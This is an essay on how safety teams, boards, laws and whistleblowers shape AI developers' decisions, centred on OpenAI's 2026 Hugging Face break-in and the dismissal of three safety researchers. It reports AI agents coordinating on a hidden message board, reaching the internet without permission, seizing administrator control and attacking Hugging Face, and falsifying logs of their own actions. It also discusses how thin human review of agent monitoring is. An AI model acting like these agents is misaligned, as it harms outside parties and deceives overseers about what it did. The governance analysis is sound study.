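In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied another problem, in which an adviser knows the facts but wants a slightly different decision than the person being advised does. In the simplest version of their model, applied here to the release of an AI system, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The safety team knows the number, but the chief executive doesn't. He has to choose a response between 0 (launch immediately) and 1 (a very long delay). He wants the response to equal the danger, while the team wants it to be higher by an amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance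 between the response and the one it wanted.

The team can't credibly report an exact number. If the chief executive believed every report, a team with a bias of 0.05 that found a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45. He would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the team would add more, until precise numbers meant nothing. The team can still report rough categories credibly, because exaggerating by a whole category would produce a longer delay than it wants. If b is the team's bias, the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N−1)b < 1.

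With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the team can use at most three. With b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two messages, but it must be less than 1. The team therefore sends the same message whatever the danger, and its advice carries no information.

The categories also differ in size. With a bias of 0.05, "low" covers dangers from 0 to 0.13, "medium" goes up to 0.47, and "high" covers everything above that. The chief executive responds to the middle of the reported category, which is 0.73 for "high", so he orders the same delay for a danger of 0.5 as for one of 0.95. A team with a reputation for caution can convince him that a model is safe, but if it reported a "high" danger last month, it can't convince him that today's is much worse.

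The pattern reverses when management reports to a board committee and wants slightly less caution than the directors do. With a bias of the same size, "low" covers every danger from 0 to 0.53, so the most reassuring report is also the vaguest. Directors therefore have good reason to hear from the safety team as well as management, although the model has only one adviser.

Both models leave out a lot. Crawford and Sobel's adviser can only make claims that nobody can check, whereas a safety team has test results and logs that other people can check, which should let it communicate much more. Both models describe a single decision, but colleagues who work together for years can earn a reputation for accuracy. The chief executive may not know which way an adviser is biased, since a safety lead who is afraid for her job might understate a danger. The models also assume that people with the relevant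 facts understand them. In a large company, staff may misread what they see, or tell one department and not another, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Who at OpenAI knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

These last omissions seem to have mattered at OpenAI in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

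| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a cyberattack test and found they were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
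| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service and told its maker about the security flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible | They stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

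The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to discover it. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI’s loss of control*.

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware on 5 July, more than a week later, that the board existed or that the agents' communication was important. Those leaders dealt with the damaged service and the cyber tests started again, although some of their colleagues could have told them that the agents were also working together.

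In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the on-call staff had real authority on 27 June, because they understood the test better than anyone above them and the company followed their advice. But nothing suggests that they were biased towards carrying on. A test of whether a model can conduct cyberattacks is supposed to produce something that looks like an attack, so the activity may have seemed normal. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That sounds a lot like what Diane Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers got used to damaged seals.

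Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Outsiders hear about the alerts that came before a disaster, but not about similar alerts that led to nothing. Not For Private Gain argues OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the break-in. OpenAI accepts only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI now plans to specify which incidents staff must report to their superiors, who may pause or end an activity and who approves a restart. This suggests that these rules were not clear enough in June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which did not cover these tests at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI judged its own system after it knew what the system had to find.

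One warning did reach senior executives, so missing information doesn't explain everything. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed senior executives months before the break-in to warn that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures, while a spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously.

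Other employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. A chief executive who leaves a subject to others has a low E for it. But Altman relied on people outside the safety team for security, so his inattention did not necessarily give that team more influence.

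Crawford and Sobel's model offers a charitable explanation for the executives' reply. They may have expected employees who worry about security to ask for more of it than the company needed, and so discounted the emails. A sceptic would say they understood the warning and preferred to keep to the schedule. The emails alone can't show which explanation is right, but under either one a clearer chain of reporting would not have been enough.

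Even less is known about the directors. OpenAI does not mention them in its account of May, June and early July. It says its established safety governance, including oversight by the Safety and Security Committee, has covered the investigation and the repairs, but both came after the break-in. Nobody has publicly established whether the committee heard about any of the earlier signs. Its power to halt a release was no use in June if it had not heard about them. If it had, the directors either made the same mistake as the on-call staff or also accepted the executives' view of the schedule.

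OpenAI invited outsiders to examine narrower questions about the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repairs or the earlier incidents during training, so it can't show who in the company knew what.

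The reviewers also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the logs assessed, though only on a small scale. A director relying on a safety team's evidence might therefore have read something untrue even in the complete file.

### Models that never reach a release review

OpenAI's agents in the break-in ran on two models. The one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a small number of employees used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. A committee that reviews models shortly before release might never have heard of it.

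The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring, as Not For Private Gain quotes them, let the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", not only releases, so it could have asked about the prototype. But a release has a date and a final review, and management has to prepare evidence for it. There may be no similar occasion when researchers start testing a prototype or give it access to more of the company's systems. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's safety review before employees start using a model, but whether the committee sees the results is not public.

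A company's rules may also treat internally used models differently. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models the company uses internally, whereas its Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models it makes available to outsiders. The Frontier Governance Framework is the one California can enforce, and it is weakest on internal use, where the 2026 incident happened.

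The assessment of how dangerous an internal model is can also stay inside the company. After the break-in, critics asked whether the prototype had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which would have required a halt to development. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading it had. OpenAI did not answer the question, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). If OpenAI had released the model commercially, it would normally have had to publish some account of the model's abilities, which outsiders could have compared with the threshold.

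Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend what developers should reveal about the models they use for their own research and engineering, including how long a model works without human direction, who has access to it, which uses the company forbids, and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that publishing some of this could help competitors or embarrass the company, so they would give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. These objections are much weaker when the information goes to the developer's own board committee, which can keep it confidential and is supposed to hear embarrassing news.

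A committee that received all this would still depend on a long chain of summaries. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's figures imply that at most one in 10,000 records of its internal coding work goes to further review.

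Oversight can be good even when people review such low shares of the work, since most of it is presumably harmless. Banks don't have a person look at every card payment either. The quality of the oversight depends on whether the monitors select the right 50 records, which is hard for a person to check without reading many of the others.

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still make the most important decisions, including whether to release a model, but they expect companies to start handing some of these decisions to AI agents. Even if companies don't, a chief executive or a committee could keep all of their formal authority while understanding less and less of the work it covers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that would give more influence to whoever summarizes that work for them, and AI systems increasingly write these summaries.

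### How long the testers have

A safety team also needs time to gather information. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. According to Windows Central's summary of the report, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, staff and outside groups had "just days" to evaluate the company's latest models. A source said the tests had become less thorough.

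Management can weaken a team in this way without changing any of its rights, and while still consulting it before every launch. Suppose a shorter schedule halves the team's chance of working out the best option, from 60% to 30%, while the chief executive's chance stays at 30%. The team then decides in 21% of cases instead of 42%, and the chance that neither works out the best option rises from 28% to 49%.

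Short testing can be enough. A small update to a familiar model may need little more than automated tests, which can run in hours. Other work, such as laboratory studies or a skilled person's attempts to draw out a hidden ability, is much harder to speed up.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. The executives' reply to the two employees suggests that release dates were still putting pressure on testing at OpenAI before July. But questions from the Safety and Security Committee delayed some models, and OpenAI slowed part of its development after the break-in. No developer appears to publish how many days its testers had with each model, so outsiders can't tell whether that time has gone up or down since 2025. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish a comparison of building time with checking time, which would help answer this.

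The outside review of the Hugging Face incident is a small example of how a few more days can help reviewers correct a mistake. OpenAI at first planned for the reviewers to spend two days at its offices. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. Wijk and colleagues had thought that a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been giving orders to many of the others.

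## Executive power over posts, budgets and dissent

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's technical contact for outside reviewers studying the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after the reviewers published their report. He and the company disagree about the reason, but nobody disputes that management had the power to dismiss him. Managers can also close a safety team or deny it computing power, even if its members have good evidence and a right to be heard.

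### Closing a team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, *Fortune* reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

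Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so a shortage weakens them even if no one overrules their findings. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, senators asked whether the company planned to honour that promise. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing power to safety across the whole company. That is a different promise, because safety work across a company can include routine filters that management would want anyway. The original promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total.

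The table compares the Superalignment team with four others that companies closed or merged.

| Team | When it ended | Company's reason | Where the staff went | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | To spread the work across its research groups | Both leaders left; others joined different teams | A co-founder, John Schulman, took over alignment research, but left in August 2024 |
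| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Its head had resigned | Other departments | Economic research continued under the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Six or seven people joined other teams; the head became "chief futurist" | OpenAI said the staff would do similar work elsewhere |
| Ethics and Society, Microsoft | Cut in October 2022, closed in March 2023 | General job cuts; Microsoft said it had more people on responsible AI elsewhere | Many changed teams in 2022; the last seven or so lost their jobs | A central office still set the rules |
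| Responsible AI, Meta | November 2023 | To expand the work as its AI products grew | Mostly the generative AI group, some to AI infrastructure | Meta said they would keep working on responsible AI |

The Microsoft case has the best evidence about motive. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, the journalists who reported the closure of the Ethics and Society team, obtained a recording of a meeting where an executive explained the first cuts. He said that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft may well have employed more people on responsible AI in total, as it said, but its central office wrote the rules, while the Ethics and Society team had helped product designers apply them.

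A merger can also give staff more influence. Some ethics staff told interviewers that product teams kept release dates secret from them. A safety researcher who works inside a product team at least knows the launch date. To tell whether a team gained or lost from a merger, an outsider would want to know who sets its members' goals and pay afterwards, whether they can still send a worrying result to someone above the head of the product, and whether they have as much computing power as before. The best evidence would be a count of the decisions the team changed before and after the merger, but companies publish almost no information on any of these points.

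Narrow technical work probably survives a merger with a product team better than broad questions do, because the team can use a better filter but has less use for a colleague who asks whether the company should build the next model at all. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, asked such questions. When he resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, and he gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

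OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how hard such changes are to interpret. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to work on healthcare as an intern. OpenAI then spread the team's work across several groups and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

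This may have helped, because one group now judged every safeguard, but it may also have made responsibility harder to trace. Another former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". By the end of 2025 the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness, which suggests it had found that it needed one.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

A company can also dismiss one critic and leave the team in place. The best-known early case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 her managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google refused them, she would agree a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited an email in which she had criticised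 the company to colleagues. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, but the company did not take Gebru back. In February 2021 it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. It also promised to change how it reviewed research papers and handled the departure of senior staff.

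Google's managers won the employment dispute but did not stop the paper from appearing in March 2021, and the dispute made it far better known. The team, however, lost both of its leaders within three months.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates this to 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead the company's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

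The most detailed account comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which the Indian newspaper Mint republished. It describes two disagreements in the summer of 2026 over what outsiders should know. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from the outside reviewers, while Korbak worried that they would see too little. Balesni had helped write a proposal that developers should not build models whose reasoning people can't read, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher with a similar proposal, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Greenblatt was one of the reviewers of the break-in.

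On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the story. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*.

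Both sides have since explained themselves in some detail. OpenAI gave statements to several news outlets and published a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express reprints. The researchers replied in their own posts and in an open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

| Disputed point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | A pretext: they had spoken out on safety or worked closely with outsiders |
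| Sharing secrets | The mishandling went beyond their work with the outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice |
| An executive's emails, which Wang could read | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
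| The explanation they received | Individual employment matters are generally private | Spoken reasons only, with no written account |

OpenAI's account is more plausible than some of its critics allow. Developers have good commercial reasons to protect the designs of their models, and a company that publishes details of a breach may reveal the secret or expose itself to a lawsuit. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow AI development. The company evidently did not dismiss most of them, so signing alone can't have led to dismissal. Investigators also can't check what someone sent if the messages have disappeared.

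The researchers also have good arguments. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told Balesni he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing on X, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but has not published any specific examples, so outsiders cannot judge whether the penalty fits the offence.

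Both sides may also be sincere. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers may have followed their team's customs while the security staff applied a stricter standard. Balesni himself has considered an innocent explanation. Part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation by paranoid people who had slept too little, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If some of the other employees whom the security staff questioned had also used disappearing messages with outsiders but kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain what else the three had done.

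The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor models, and to set out how staff may work with outsiders. Management answered through a research leader, who told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI repeated in its public note two days later that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said it supported these requests whether or not it did.

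None of the three bodies is known to have power over dismissals. The committee could perhaps claim it, because its approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security, and removing two people who had investigated a serious safety incident might count as such an action. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this. Even without a say in dismissals, a committee that relies on safety staff for information has a strong interest in which of them management dismisses.

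On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and with whom, whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to dismiss people who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November but had no power to compel a response. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly, and no outside body seems to have made a finding on the dismissals. OpenAI did sign agreements with four outside assessors that month, but all three researchers regard the terms as a retreat from the employee-like access that Altman had promised, according to thezvi.

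Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but it is easy to believe, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its silence about the offence may deter conduct it says it wants.

### Leaving, staying and speaking up

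In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty to the organisation makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Voice is most effective when leaving is possible but not too easy, because managers can ignore someone who will never leave, and someone who can leave without regret may not bother to complain.

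Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 researchers are very worried about safety. If a quarter of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others resign each year, about 8 worried researchers and 58 others remain after three years. The worried share falls from 20% to about 13%, even though the developer has dismissed no one.

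Hirschman's theory fits AI safety staff with one complication. Somebody who stops buying a bad product no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who thinks a company may cause a global catastrophe is in the same danger after resigning. Hirschman thought such harm gives people a reason to stay and argue, or to leave in public protest.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The immediate result was the opposite of what he wanted, because OpenAI closed his team. But later that month the board created the Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only advise. Bad publicity from his departure may have encouraged the board, although it had other reasons to want a committee. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and losing his expertise to a competitor may have worried OpenAI's managers more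 than his criticism did.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing in his letter that "the world is in peril". According to Scripps News, he suggested that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values guided its actions. He made no specific request of Anthropic in the letter, so nobody could say whether the company had responded. Later that month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week as Sharma, objected more specifically that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company reasons to manipulate its users. Neither resignation is known to have changed a decision.

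Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had the most visible consequences. He left within days of reading METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely and reached lawmakers. Dario Amodei and Altman then endorsed pacing and promised outside evaluators more access. Coxon probably affected when they did so, but the break-in and METR's report had already put the companies under pressure. Without them, his letter might have attracted as little response as Sharma's.

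In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked companies to let staff criticise them, to create anonymous ways of reporting risks to directors and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They had reason to worry about retaliation, because journalists had just discovered that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI had dropped that condition in May.

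The letter probably had its main effects through politics. Senators soon asked OpenAI about its staff agreements, and anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* describes. Some of the letter's requests later appeared in California law. The signatories were a small minority inside OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed at the time that most employees seemed content and jobs there were still in great demand.

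"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. More than a thousand employees of leading developers signed it, and Wang guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at those companies. Two months later, after Coxon's resignation, executives adopted the letter's vocabulary, but they themselves promised less, mainly better access for outsiders. The letter also had no clear penalty for refusal, unlike the threat to resign that helped bring Altman back in 2023.

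By November 2026 the concern had spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some thought companies should stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would put profits first, and several said executives were out of touch with the danger.

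OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. A company spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is a fair answer to employees who want to reserve the strongest models for internal use, where they might never face a release review. After the report, Representative Greg Casar wrote that the American people deserved to hear directly from these employees, and he urged Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. It is too early to say whether the report had any other effect. The number of people who spoke to a journalist anonymously suggests that staff still disagree with management, but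 that many prefer not to do so openly.

### What the law protects

The Right to Warn letter argued that American whistleblower laws are of limited use to AI staff because they focus on illegal acts, while most of the risks that worried the signatories were unregulated, The Verge Today reports. An employee who warns that a lawful release is reckless may therefore lack the protection given to one who reports fraud to the authorities. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but whether it covers a campaign about product safety is much less clear.

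California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

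The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. That gives directors information that doesn't depend on management's summaries, but a model could go on sale before the next reports reach the board.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on older laws. It also doesn't protect people who go to a journalist or an outside researcher, so it would probably not have covered the three researchers' messages to Greenblatt. Balesni's conversations with a board member are closer to what the law covers, but a general proposal for an industry standard may not count as a report of a specific danger.

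Violations of SB 53 itself are easier to report, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. An employee who reports such a failure to the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. However, the company writes the framework, so if it removes a promise to stop development at some level of danger, employees also lose their protection for reporting that development continued past that level.

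### Works councils and elected directors

Legal protection helps after a company has retaliated against someone. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, proposes giving employees more power beforehand. It suggests that they could press for an elected representative on the board and for works councils, which represent staff and advise executives. It argues that AI developers depend unusually heavily on their researchers. One technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, and the best earned $5 million or more a year. Researchers are also closer to the technology than executives and may notice its flaws sooner.

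The essay acknowledges that this power has limits. A single employee may be unable to stop a release, executives control the enormous training budgets, and others replace those who resign. Its main claim also concerns the scarcest researchers, who may not be the ones worried about safety. A company could give in to the people who know how to train its next model and still ignore those who test it.

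Another objection is that staff at these companies often own shares. Suppose a researcher holds $4 million of stock and a two-month delay would reduce the company's value by 3%, costing her $120,000 on paper. She might still vote for the delay, but she would have a reason to hope the risk was small, and so would colleagues who know much less about the test results. Brookings expects employees to care less about the share price than executives do, but accepts that there is no sharp line between workers and owners at these companies. In the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

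If Wang's estimate is about right and employees at a typical developer elected one director, signers of the pacing letter would cast at most a tenth of the votes. Others may agree with them without having signed, but a candidate who promised faster launches could easily win, and management could then cite the result as the staff's view. Letting only safety staff elect the director would avoid this, though managers could still influence the result through whom they hire.

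Works councils depend less on what the majority of employees want, because some of their rights apply to individual cases. In Germany an employer must give the works council its reasons before dismissing anyone, and a dismissal without that step is void. The council can usually only object to a dismissal, not prevent it. Its own members are very hard to dismiss. A council with the same rights at OpenAI could not have saved the three researchers' jobs, but the company would have had to explain its reasons to someone outside management before it acted.

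## Whether law and outside evaluators strengthen internal bodies

Laws on AI can help safety staff in much the same way as a works council. These laws can require a company to explain in writing why it went ahead with a release, and let someone the chief executive can't fire read the explanation. They rarely give anyone inside the company a vote on the release.

### What an objection gains from a law

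The safety lead in the earlier invented example wanted a two-week delay that would cost $20 million in sales. Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will cause a serious accident. If it does, he thinks there is a 20% chance that investigators will discover he overruled her, which would cost the company another $300 million in damages and lost contracts. Overruling her adds an expected cost of $6 million (0.1 × 0.2 × $300 million), which is less than the $20 million lost by delaying, so he launches.

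If a law required the company to record such objections and hand the record to a regulator after an accident, investigators would certainly find hers. The expected cost of overruling her would rise to $30 million, making the delay cheaper, even though her formal authority would be unchanged. The ethics staff who told interviewers that the law was their most effective argument relied on much the same calculation.

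If an outside auditor repeats the safety team's test and gets the same result, executives have less reason to dismiss the team's warning as exaggerated. An auditor who reports to the directors also gives them a source of information that management doesn't control.

The help that law and outside evaluators give internal bodies depends on people keeping honest written records. A chief executive who worries about those records may ask for objections by phone, or choose a safety lead who seldom objects.

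### Why enforcement can shrink promises

Companies are tempted to promise less once a promise can be enforced, partly because of cost. Under California's SB 53, a large developer risks a fine of up to $1 million each time it breaks its own published framework. If keeping a promise means a delay that costs $20 million, the company would save money by breaking the promise and paying the fine. But deleting the promise beforehand costs almost nothing, so even a small fine gives the company's lawyers a reason to suggest it. A weak penalty can therefore reduce the number of promises without doing much to deter companies from breaking the rest.

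A lawsuit deters a company more than the fine alone would, because it brings bad publicity and may expose internal documents. But that also gives lawyers more reason to cut the company's written promises. Legislators can avoid this problem by deciding what a company must do, instead of enforcing whatever it chooses to write. Current rules vary widely in how far they do this.

### What the rules ask of a company's internal governance

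The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers the most detailed guidance. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

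The code's safety chapter divides responsibility for risk into four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees the work. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and can't also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit checks the whole process and reports to the overseers. A company that adopts all four is presumed to have complied, though it may choose another structure that suits it better.

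Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, but the code sets no amounts. On independence, the code calls for a culture in which staff can challenge decisions and have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It also requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

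This is close to what Jonas Schuett and other advocates of internal audit proposed. It creates a senior job for someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch. It doesn't give that person a veto, and a chief executive can still appoint somebody agreeable.

SB 53 prescribes much less. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. A developer with a weak committee could comply by describing the committee accurately. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which at least lets critics see what was removed.

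Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their value to internal bodies will depend on what the auditors examine. Directors who want to delay a release will get much more help from an auditor who checks whether the safeguards work than from one who only confirms that their committee met on the right dates. OpenAI seems comfortable with these state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company proposed in June 2026 to write the California, Illinois and New York measures into federal law. It may want a single national standard, or it may have concluded that the duties are easy to comply with.

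In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and name an independent committee of directors. The committee will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

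The committee would probably make the least difference at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described little or no role for the board in their 2025 safety frameworks, so a committee that hears directly from safety staff could make a real difference there. But the four commitments don't mention a power to delay a release. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, so any independent director there serves only as long as he is willing to keep them.

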